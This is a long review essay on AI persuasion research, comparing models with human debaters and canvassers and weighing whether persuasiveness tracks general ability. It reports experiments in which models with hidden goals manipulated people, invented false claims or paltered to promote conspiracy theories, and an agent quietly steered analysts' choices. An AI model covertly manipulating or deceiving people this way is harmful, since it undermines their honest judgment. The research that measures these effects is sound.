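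Knowledge and reasoning are also different, even though benchmark scores for the two rise together. The contests did not test their effects on persuasion separately. Researchers could do this by giving a small model a prepared list of relevant claims, so that it needed less knowledge of its own. If it then persuaded people about as well as a large model did, most of the connection between persuasion and general ability would come from knowledge that anyone could supply. If it still did much worse, choosing and arranging claims would look more like a reasoning skill.

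The donation experiment is harder to interpret because it had no slowed version of the AI. Claude was instructed to give facts about what donations achieve, but in earlier work information-dense conversations were less effective at changing behaviour than at changing attitudes. Claude's lead over the canvassers may therefore have a different source from the lead in the policy debates.

### How much people differ in persuasiveness

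None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the models' average. The best was a coached debater at 9.9 points, which was 4.0 points short. (These estimates allow for luck by pulling extreme results towards the group average.)

Persuaders within each group differed little in their effects. According to the researchers' statistical model, a new persuader from the same population as the tournament winners would have a 0.09% chance of beating the AI. If persuaders' true effects follow a bell curve, that chance would put the AI about 3.1 standard deviations above the group's average. The gap was about 6.7 points, so one standard deviation was roughly 2.1 points. The standard deviation among the debaters must have been smaller, because their average was closer to the AI's and their chance of beating it was no greater.

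With so little variation, a stable individual skill is hard to measure. Each tournament winner had about 11 conversations in the main experiment. Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 24 points and that starting and final ratings correlate at 0.8. Adjusting for the starting rating leaves a standard deviation of about 14.4 points, and the random error in a persuader's average over 11 conversations is about 4.3 points. The reliability of a ranking of these persuaders would then be

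$$\frac{2.1^2}{2.1^2 + 4.3^2} \approx 0.19$$

Suppose the true correlation between persuasive skill and intelligence in this group is 0.40, and the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9. The expected correlation in the data would be 0.40 × √(0.19 × 0.9) ≈ 0.17. With 87 people, the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.36. A study that found no link between intelligence and persuasion in this group would therefore be weak evidence against one. Raising the reliability of the persuasion measure from 0.19 to 0.8 would take nearly 190 conversations per person, or about 44 hours of chatting.

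The tournament suggests that some stable skill exists, because its winners beat random laypeople by 2.5 points in new conversations, where earlier luck wouldn't have helped them. But the winners also had better pay, more practice and four days' notice of the task, so skill could account for well under 2.5 points.

Models are easier to study in this respect because one model can hold thousands of conversations without getting tired or learning from them. Researchers can therefore measure its average effect as precisely as their budget allows. The limiting factor is the number of sufficiently different models.

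### Differences between the models

The AI persuaders were GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20 and two versions of Claude Opus, 4.1 and 4.6. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the best, which is why they chose it for the donation experiment. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, puts both Claude models ahead of the others. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models on American participants and also found Claude models the most persuasive.

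Two research teams found that Claude led, using different participants and issues, so the lead is less likely to be a fluke. It may reflect a lasting effect of developers' post-training choices on persuasiveness. General progress in the field doesn't fully explain the ranking, since Opus 4.1 is older than GPT-5.4. But the contests were a poor test of whether benchmark scores predict persuasiveness. Different experiments used different models, and the instruction to focus on information may have suited Claude better than the GPT models, as a similar instruction did in the American trials.

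## Whether persuasion is one skill across tasks and settings

Claude's lead in both the British and the American trials suggests that persuasiveness is partly a stable property of a model. But both sets of trials measured opinions about policy in short conversations with paid participants. If the same models are no better than others at raising money or keeping up a lie, then "persuasion" covers several skills, and each could relate to reasoning differently.

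Most models may find it easier to influence people about money than about health. That alone wouldn't count against a single skill, just as every cyclist is slower uphill but the best cyclists still tend to win. What matters is whether the models keep the same order from one task to another. A simple way to write this is

$$y_{mt} = \mu + a_m + b_t + c_{mt}$$

where $y_{mt}$ is the true persuasive effect of model $m$ on task $t$, $\mu$ is the overall average, $b_t$ is how easy the task is for every model, $a_m$ is the model's advantage on all tasks, and $c_{mt}$ is its advantage on that task alone. If the task-specific advantages are unrelated to one another, the correlation between models' effects on any two tasks is

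$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2}$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations of the general and specific advantages. With invented values of 2 points and 1 point, the correlation is 0.8, and persuasion is close to one skill. Swap the values and it falls to 0.2. Estimating it takes several models on several tasks, and few studies have both.

### One model in three domains and three countries

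Akbulut and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of tasks, but with only one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Their nine experiments had 10,101 participants (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). About a third read the slanted information cards. Another third talked to the model when it had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues (explicit steering). The rest talked to the model when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation (non-explicit steering).

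Each domain had its own decision, followed by two chances to act on it:

- In public policy, the model argued for or against a national policy. Participants could then sign a petition and give up part of their bonus to a campaign group.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 or its local equivalent between a steady fund and a riskier one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a bonus on their choice.
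- In health, they chose between two food supplements, one more effective but more likely to have side effects. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who started neutral or on the model's side moved further toward that side, and as flipped if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint of the scale.

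| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Both kinds of steering beat the cards | Both beat the cards, explicit by more | Non-explicit did worse than the cards |
| Belief flipped | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Explicit beat the cards and non-explicit |
| Petition or adviser | Both beat the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
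| Giving or staking money | No significant difference | Both beat the cards | No significant difference |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Some of that gap may have little to do with its skill. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, so the model was compared against a stronger baseline. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

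They conclude that a result in one domain poorly predicts results in the others, which is a good reason to test a model in every domain where people will use it. But this doesn't settle whether persuasion is one skill, because testing a single model can't show whether models rank in the same order across domains. All the variation in the table could come from differences between tasks ($b_t$) that would affect any model.

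A smaller experiment found a similar difference between domains. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes work by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Advisers with a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones. At least three-quarters of participants still called these advisers helpful.

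Outcomes also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US usually did not differ from each other. These comparisons used the raw rates of each outcome rather than the difference from card readers, so they partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or give up a bonus. This makes them weaker evidence of how much a model can influence people there.

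Manipulation and success were also only loosely connected. In the policy conversations, the only ones in which the researchers counted manipulative cues, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a cue under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed, and those that disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on the person's environment were more likely to. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

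### Changing beliefs and changing behaviour

In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to take the actions on offer, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which covers petitions and donations as well as opinions, reports a similar mismatch. It found no correlation between a model's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

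Noise weakens correlations, and whether someone signs a petition is a cruder measure than a 100-point scale, so the true correlation may well be above zero. The mismatch between attitudes and petition signing is more convincing because information explained only the changes in attitude. If the two outcomes respond to different tactics, a developer who tunes a model for one may not improve it on the other.

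This matters for separability because almost all the evidence on scale, post-training and claim density concerns attitudes. Supplying many relevant facts draws on knowledge, which improves with initial training. Getting someone to act on a view they already hold may depend more on timing, asking directly or making the action easy, and nobody has shown that these improve with scale. The donation contest with canvassers is slight evidence that the two skills go together, since the model that was best at changing opinions also raised more money than professionals. But it was the only model in that experiment, so another might have raised more.

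A model can influence people without changing their opinions. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses games in which a model tries to deceive people or get a secret out of them. Someone can give away a secret without changing their mind about whether it should stay secret, perhaps because the question seemed harmless. A model could win such games by asking clever questions and keeping track of the answers. The reasoning models in MindGames were weak at this, as they asked few questions and simply supplied facts. Testing the same models in these games and in an opinion trial would show whether they rank in the same order in both.

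### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared two opposite tasks using the same procedure. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then talked to a model that argued for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when promoting a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when debunking one. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

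On average, then, models were no more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but the distribution of effects differed. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model debunked the theory, compared with 7% when it promoted it. Promotion more often left people with a modest feeling that there might be some truth to the theory.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its debunking remained about as effective, at 11.0 points, but its promotion fell to 4.6. In about 15% of the promoting conversations, the model ended up not arguing for the theory, often because the accurate facts it had started to present pointed the other way. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. If the remaining 85% raised belief by $x$ points, then

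$$0.852x - 0.148 \times 14.4 = 4.55$$

and $x$ is about 7.8. So of the roughly 7 points that promotion lost compared with ordinary GPT-4o, about 4 came from weaker arguments and 3 from conversations in which the model didn't do as instructed.

Even the truthful version raised belief by almost 8 points when it tried to. It selected suggestive facts and left out their context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. Paltering takes some skill at choosing true statements that will create a false impression, much as the prosecutor in Bayesian persuasion must choose which facts to reveal.

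The fourth experiment comes closest to testing whether both tasks depend on one skill. It used four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Three of the models usually followed their instructions.

| Model | Promoting (points) | Debunking (points) | Average | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 20.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 19.7 | 82% |
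| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 20.7 | 89% |

The three models ranked in opposite order at promoting conspiracy theories and at debunking them. Their averages across the two tasks are within a point of one another, so on these figures the models hardly differ in general persuasive skill ($a_m$), and nearly all the variation between them is specific to the task ($c_{mt}$). Chance alone would reverse the order of three models one time in six, but the size of the reversal is harder to attribute to chance. Claude led Gemini by 7.1 points at promoting and trailed it by 8.2 at debunking, a swing of 15.3 points with a margin of error of about 9. Gemini also failed to argue for the theory in 12% of its promoting conversations, compared with 3% for Claude, which may account for part of the swing.

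These results don't rule out a general persuasive skill. The three models came from leading companies at about the same time, so we would expect any general differences between them to be small. Ordinary GPT-4o, a much older model, averaged about 12 points across the two tasks, compared with about 20 for the newer models. This comparison is rough because the experiments recruited participants separately and gave the models somewhat different instructions, but effects in both directions seem to have grown together from one generation to the next. Among the newer models, a model's effect in one direction does little to predict its effect in the other. A study that pooled old and new models would therefore find a strong general factor in persuasion, while a study of only the current leaders might find none.

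Among the models in the table that made false claims, the most persuasive made them least often, which fits the earlier finding that inaccurate claims don't add to persuasion. The truthfulness instruction still reduced promotion. Perhaps arguing for a false theory requires some false claims, but making more than that doesn't increase persuasion.

#### Willingness to argue

The fourth model, GPT-5.2, argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. It mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Its persuasion score on this task would be very low because of how OpenAI trained it, and would not measure how well it could argue for a conspiracy theory if it tried.

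Willingness to persuade also varies by topic. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. But Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories 97% of the time. A correlation between models' scores on two persuasion tasks therefore reflects both skill and each company's restrictions on topics, unless the researchers check that every model tried to persuade.

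#### Belief and sharing

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After promotion, it rose by only 4 to 9 points for the three models that complied, and none of those increases was statistically significant, even though beliefs had moved about equally far in both directions. People may accept a doubtful claim privately but still not want to share it publicly.

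For individuals, the correlation between change in belief and change in sharing was 0.41 after promotion and 0.34 after debunking, so more than 80% of the variation in one was unexplained by the other. The posts were hypothetical, but the gap between belief and sharing is in line with the results for petitions and donations.

### Persuasion without the target's knowledge

Everyone in these trials had agreed to talk to a stranger or a chatbot for a study. Users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView had not agreed to take part when researchers in Zurich secretly used accounts run by GPT-4o to reply to them. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds. In OpenAI's test with paid raters, GPT-4o's replies to similar posts reached about the 78th percentile.

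The experiment was a serious breach of research ethics. The forum's users had not agreed to take part and did not know they were arguing with a model. The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

Linch argues that the dishonesty makes the result more realistic, because someone using AI to do harm would lie too. That is a fair point about risk, but the dishonesty makes the result harder to use as a measure of skill. The persuasion could have come from made-up personal histories, which take little reasoning to invent. The two percentiles also measure different things, because OpenAI's raters were not defending their own opinions. The gap of more than a standard deviation may come from the lies, the setting or the scoring method. Visitors to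 r/ChangeMyView have asked to be argued with, which gives a persuader an unusual advantage.

### Influence on experts at work

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which fifty professional analysts spent about an hour using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to assess whether a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme had helped its members. They then recommended expanding or ending the programme. The analysts knew they were working with a model, but not that it had been given a side to argue.

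*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices that the work involved, each with two defensible options. For example, analysts had to choose whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. For each choice, a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to make an honest case, leave the data alone and change its mind if the evidence clearly pointed the other way.

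Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when it favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 points. No opinion trial has produced an effect close to this size, but the comparison is loose because most people have no prior views about yield per hectare.

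The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. But the agent also influenced the recommendation indirectly. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that nobody suspected someone had set the agent's preferences in advance. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

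Much of this influence may not be persuasion by argument. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were convinced or just went along. Some were probably convinced, since 60% of those who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed. The rest of the influence seems to come from the agent speaking first to analysts who had a deadline and no firm view.

This kind of influence could be closely tied to general ability. People let an agent run an analysis because it writes good code, and an agent that kept making mistakes would soon lose that position. General ability would then increase influence by getting the model into more decisions, without making its arguments better. The study used only one model, Claude Opus 4.8, so it can't test this. Repeating the study with a much weaker agent that had the same preferences and manner would test it.

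The design is also limited because the task used invented data, the analysts were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Another limit is that the agent was instructed to take a side. But even in a check with no assigned preferences, the agent settled on the same five options in 91% of runs, so an agent that many analysts use could push their work in one direction without anyone intending it.

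### The small visible effect in the world

In the autumn of 2026, three commentators discussed why, if language models out-argue champion debaters, nobody can point to an election they have swung. They agree that the effects are real in experiments and small outside them, but they explain the gap differently.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections and in foreign influence operations and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost heavily, while polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five, none of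 which got beyond the second level of a six-point scale of reach.

Little of this bears on skill in conversation. An advertisement made with AI is still an advertisement, and poll errors have many causes. The text-message figure is more useful, because it shows how little would be visible even if the chatbots were as good as those in the trials. The average effect on all the voters a campaign targets is roughly

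$$\text{effect on the electorate} = \text{share who engage} \times \text{effect on each}$$

If 1.7% of people reply to a chatbot and each moves by 10 points, the average movement is 0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points. A chatbot twice as persuasive would raise this to 0.34 points, which is still too small to see in any election result. So the lack of a visible swing in elections is compatible with very skilled chatbots that hardly anyone talks to.

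Tadepalli largely accepts this. He calls the experiments persuasion on "easy mode", because participants have volunteered their attention and may not hold their views strongly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. By that estimate, the cost of reaching people reduces the models' advantage but doesn't remove it.

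Linch attributes more of the gap to skill, partly because of a broader definition of persuasion that includes capturing attention, building relationships and influencing crowds as well as winning arguments. By that definition, Linch places current systems between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional, giving more weight to their modest visible impact than to the experiments. But Linch thinks experiments may not show everything the models can do.

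Much of this disagreement is about whether getting people to listen counts as part of persuasive skill. A good canvasser can keep people listening at the door, so it seems artificial to ignore that ability when judging canvassers. But a chatbot's response rate also depends on spam filters, the sender's name and how many other campaigns texted that week.

If the shortfall is due to a lack of skill, broad persuasion has lagged behind general reasoning, which has improved enormously. That would be evidence that the two are separable, which is reassuring for now because better reasoning wouldn't automatically make models more persuasive. But models could then also gain the missing skills without better reasoning, for instance if a company trained them on which opening messages get replies. Neither a mathematics benchmark nor an opinion trial would detect that improvement.

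If reach is the main limit on models' influence, their limited influence in the world is not evidence for or against separability. That evidence would have to come from controlled trials, where the models already have people's attention. If reach is the main limit, influence could also rise sharply without any change in the models, because a company could put an existing one where people were already listening. Anthropic's analysts had put their agent in that position before the experiment began.

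Trust depends partly on the model and partly on the listener. Across their four experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued, by 5.4 points for each standard deviation of trust, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. If models lack people's trust, training them to build rapport could increase it somewhat without improving their reasoning, although warmth did little for trust in the flood-barrier experiment. A record of being right would also increase trust, but achieving one depends on general ability.

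A fairly cheap experiment could help decide between these explanations. A campaign could randomly split a list of voters between human texters and a chatbot. For half the list, both would use the same opening message and sender's name, and for the other half they would write their own. The campaign would then survey everyone on the list a few weeks later. If people reply to a human's own opening far more often than to a chatbot's, the models lack a skill that matters. If hardly anyone replies to either, the problem is text messaging as a medium.

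## Forecasting persuasive ability

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted on social media that AI would far surpass people at persuasion well before it did so in general intelligence. He thought this could lead to "some very strange outcomes", according to *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023).

Altman's prediction concerns only the order in which AI passes two human standards, so it does not by itself imply that persuasion is separable from general ability. Suppose persuasive skill rose in step with a general capability score, and AI overtook the best human persuaders at a score of 60 but reached superhuman general intelligence only at 100. Altman would be right, even though persuasive skill could be predicted perfectly from the score. The prediction implies separability only if persuasion gets ahead for some other reason,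 such as training aimed at it.

The contests with human experts, which began in October 2025, are the best evidence in Altman's favour. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, the best models of mid-2025 succeeded a little over 40% of the time on software tasks that take a person an hour. So models could out-argue champion debaters in text while still often failing at an hour's programming.

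But their lead over the debaters disappeared when they had to write at human speed and length, and a short text conversation is only one kind of persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, reserves "superhuman" for systems that are meaningfully better in several important respects than the best people, such as Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, and doesn't think current models meet that standard. General ability has also improved quickly. After the evaluation group METR published an assessment in November 2026 of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Linch came to think superhuman persuasion was somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research.

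Altman's prediction that AI would become superhuman at persuasion before it became superhuman at general intelligence was right for short text conversations on policy. For persuasion in the broad sense, it is still undecided which will come first, and it could be general intelligence.

### Three forecasting rules

A forecast of how persuasive future models will be, rather than which ability comes first, could follow one of three rules:

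- Extrapolate from compute. This requires an estimate of the compute that future models will use, and a slope that still holds at that scale.
- Extrapolate from a general capability score. This requires persuasion trials on many models, and a score that means the same thing for all of them.
- Track post-training and deployment. This requires knowing how developers prepare models for release and where people will encounter them, much of which companies keep to themselves.

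### Extrapolating from compute

If each tenfold increase in compute adds $b$ points, the predicted gain from increasing compute by a factor of $k$ is $b \log_{10} k$, or $2b$ for a hundredfold increase. The slopes from Hackenburg and colleagues' conversation trials give three different forecasts.

| Models used to estimate the slope | Predicted gain from 100 times the compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
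| All 17 | +3.2 points | +2.1 to +4.3 |
| Ten with identical post-training | +3.7 points | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Seven with developers' post-training | +0.6 points | −2.4 to +3.7 |

The researchers use the slope for all 17 models in their projection. For frontier systems the last row matters more, because companies apply their own post-training before releasing them. Much of the pooled slope's steepness comes from small open models that moved opinion by only a point or two. A model with a hundred times the compute of Grok-3 would take nearly $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations, far more than those small models took.

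The wide interval in the last row covers uncertainty about the average slope, but not how far a particular model will fall above or below the line because of its own post-training. The four models in the third trial had effects ranging from 8.6 to 11.8 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, more than twice the gain that the developers' slope predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

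The UK AI Security Institute concludes from the same trials that persuasiveness increases with scale in closed commercial models as well as open ones. The estimate for developer-trained models is positive, but its interval includes zero, so the data don't establish that persuasiveness increases with scale in closed models.

Forecasting persuasive ability for a particular year also requires forecasting compute. If the compute used for initial training grew fourfold each year (a rate chosen for illustration), the pooled slope would imply a gain of about 1 point a year, and the developers' slope would imply about 0.2. Hackenburg and colleagues think it is unclear how long investment can sustain such growth.

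A larger trial could refute the compute rule for commercial models. The slope for developer-trained models has a standard error of about 0.77. If the true slope is 0.32, the standard error would have to fall to about 0.45 for an 80% chance of ruling out the pooled slope of 1.59. That would take roughly 20 developer-trained models, instead of seven, spread over a similar range of compute.

### Trends over time

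A simpler method would be to plot persuasive effects against model release dates and extend the line, but nobody seems to have published such a series. In its trends report, the institute plots skills in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity against release date, and estimates that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete doubles about every eight months. It plots persuasion only against compute, and warns against reading any of the report as a forecast.

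*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* comes closest to showing a trend over time. The researchers added studies one at a time in order of date and recalculated the average after each. The earliest studies found models somewhat less persuasive than people, and later ones brought the average up to roughly no difference. This running average responds slowly to change and follows the dates of the studies rather than those of the models. The researchers also caution that newer studies made more use of conversation and personalisation, so the trend may reflect how the models were used.

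Results from separate trials can't simply be plotted on one trend line either. The average condition in the large political trials moved opinion by 9.4 points overall, but by 15.2 points among people who disagreed at the start. A later trial that recruited only opponents could therefore show a rise of nearly 6 points with the same models. The contests with experts used ten policies that debaters had picked as promising, always told the models to focus on information, and had longer conversations, so their AI effect of about 14 points is not evidence of progress since the earlier trials. Control groups also varied, with some reading slanted information cards and others chatting about cats.

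Including the same older model in every trial would solve much of this problem. If that model moved opinion by 9 points in one trial and 12 in the next, where a new model moved it by 14, the new model's advantage would be about 2 points rather than 5. An open model would be the best choice, because researchers can keep a copy that its developer can't alter or withdraw.

The political trials provide a rough series for one company, OpenAI. GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o both moved opinion by about 8.5 points. Two models from early 2025, GPT-4.5 and the March version of GPT-4o, moved it by 10.5 and 11.8 points respectively. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first two models would have predicted no improvement and missed a rise of 2 to 3 points within months.

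### Extrapolating from a general capability score

Capability indices combine results from many benchmarks into a single number. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, uses an index from the research group Epoch AI. It notes that the index supports only relative comparisons between models, and that Epoch acknowledges specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. A small model trained to persuade would be one such specialist. The choice of index can also affect conclusions, as one of the audit's three main findings held with Chatbot Arena ratings but not with another benchmark-based index.

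These indices mostly measure tasks with checkable answers. Tadepalli sees whether progress on such tasks extends to "fuzzy" ones as a critical question, and regards persuasion as a rare fuzzy task for which researchers can compare test results with real-world evidence.

Work on manipulation suggests that a general capability score would be a poor guide to some kinds of influence. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* cites a study by Zaman and colleagues that tested six models in six environments. The study measured how often models manipulated, and a model's rank in one environment was almost unrelated to its rank in another, with an average rank correlation of 0.055. If a capability score predicted manipulation equally well in every environment, and nothing else linked the environments, its correlation with manipulation would be only $\sqrt{0.055} \approx 0.23$. This evidence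 about persuasive skill is indirect because the study did not measure how well the manipulation worked, and six models is a small sample.

The rule may work better over several generations of models than among current rivals. For example, if differences in general ability produce a standard deviation of 2 points in persuasive effects across models from many years, and everything else produces 1 point, the correlation between ability and persuasion is $2/\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.89$. Among this year's leading models, ability might account for only 0.3 points while everything else still accounts for 1. The correlation would then fall to 0.29, although the underlying relationship is the same. A capability score could therefore help predict how persuasive models will be in five years, even if it barely helps predict which of next month's releases will be the most persuasive.

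There would be strong evidence against this rule if researchers tested several generations of models on the same issues with the same instructions and found that the newest, despite far higher scores, moved opinion no further than the oldest. The tie between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o is a small example of such a result. Costello and colleagues found large gains between GPT-4o and newer models, which supports the rule, but this evidence is less clear because it comes from separate experiments.

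### Tracking post-training and deployment

The changes that developers and users make after initial training have had the largest measured effects on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues put the best combination of model, prompt and training 6.5 points above their average condition. On the pooled slope, achieving the same gain through compute alone would take about 12,000 times as much compute. Forecasters should therefore probably focus more on how companies train and instruct their models than on the models' size.

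Knowing which company developed a model also helps somewhat in predicting how persuasive it will be. In the first experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 were about equal, and Grok 4 came last. The second experiment replaced the first three with newer models from the same companies, and Claude still ranked first and Grok 4 last. Persistent differences in how the companies post-train their models could explain this, but two experiments by one team are limited evidence.

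Forecasters can use the rule to decide what to watch, but not to predict how much persuasive ability will change, and developers disclose little about what they have changed. People outside OpenAI had no public information from which to predict that a new version of GPT-4o would gain 3.5 points. They learned of the gain from a trial after the version was in use.

Deployment matters partly because persuasion fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants from the contests with human experts, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one.

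With losses this large, how often people talk to a model could matter more than how persuasive it is in one conversation. As an invented example, if a monthly conversation always added 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survived until the next, the shift would level off at $10/(1 - 0.4) \approx 17$ points just after each conversation. In practice, later conversations may well add less than the first. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

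Deployed models also influence people in ways nobody planned. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Altman discussed why accidental persuasion by AI was more worrying than an intentional takeover. In most persuasion trials, researchers tell the model to persuade, so the trials don't measure how much it shifts the views of people who only wanted help with something else.

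Researchers could test this rule by giving several generations of open models the same post-training, instructions and reply length, and then varying the post-training within each generation. If each generation were much more persuasive than the last, while the changes in post-training made little difference, forecasters would do better to follow general progress.

### How far persuasion could rise

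All three rules could overestimate future gains if persuasion is approaching a ceiling. The rating scale imposes one limit, since someone who starts at 90 can move up by only 10 points. This may partly explain why, in the contests, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose starting opinion was at the 25th percentile but 3.7 points among those at the 75th. The average participant is still far from the end of the scale, but a psychological limit could stop gains much sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories that predict such a limit, though no trial has located it.

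The limit on how much people can read is easier to estimate. In the contests, the models wrote about 294 words per reply, or about 1,760 words over a typical six-turn conversation. At 240 words a minute, a common estimate of adult reading speed, reading that takes over seven minutes of a 14-minute conversation. Doubling the output would leave almost no time for anything but reading. Doubling the number of claims was also roughly estimated to add only about 2.6 points in the contests. Writing more may therefore not raise persuasion much unless conversations get longer or the claims get better.

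Even if models keep getting more persuasive, they can only influence people who engage with them, and Simon expects such bottlenecks to hold them back for the foreseeable future. In the midterm text-message campaign, 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbots. Of those, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, several times as long as the conversations in the trials. That is only about two or three of every thousand targeted voters, but those long conversations might matter more than the low response rate to a campaign that needs to win over a few key people rather than an electorate.

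### Why tests may underestimate models

Tests may also understate what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that it often can't fine-tune the models it tests, doesn't give them as much computation as possible while they work, and doesn't always build special software around them. In cybersecurity, better software of this kind raised one model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The persuasion gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured from their reward model is probably also a lower bound. Linch adds that ethical limits prevent researchers from testing some methods a dishonest persuader would use.

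Human persuaders may have been held back too. The contests didn't let them paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and they were talking to strangers. People who already have someone's trust, such as friends or doctors, might do much better. If so, the trials underestimate how persuasive both people and models can be, and models could be closer to "superhuman" persuasion, or further from it, than the results suggest.

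Voice would take away some of the models' present advantage, though it is often suggested as the next source of gains. A 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say at an ordinary pace, so a spoken model couldn't deliver claims much faster than a person. Any gain would have to come from tone, rapport or the feeling of talking to someone. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which skilled, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

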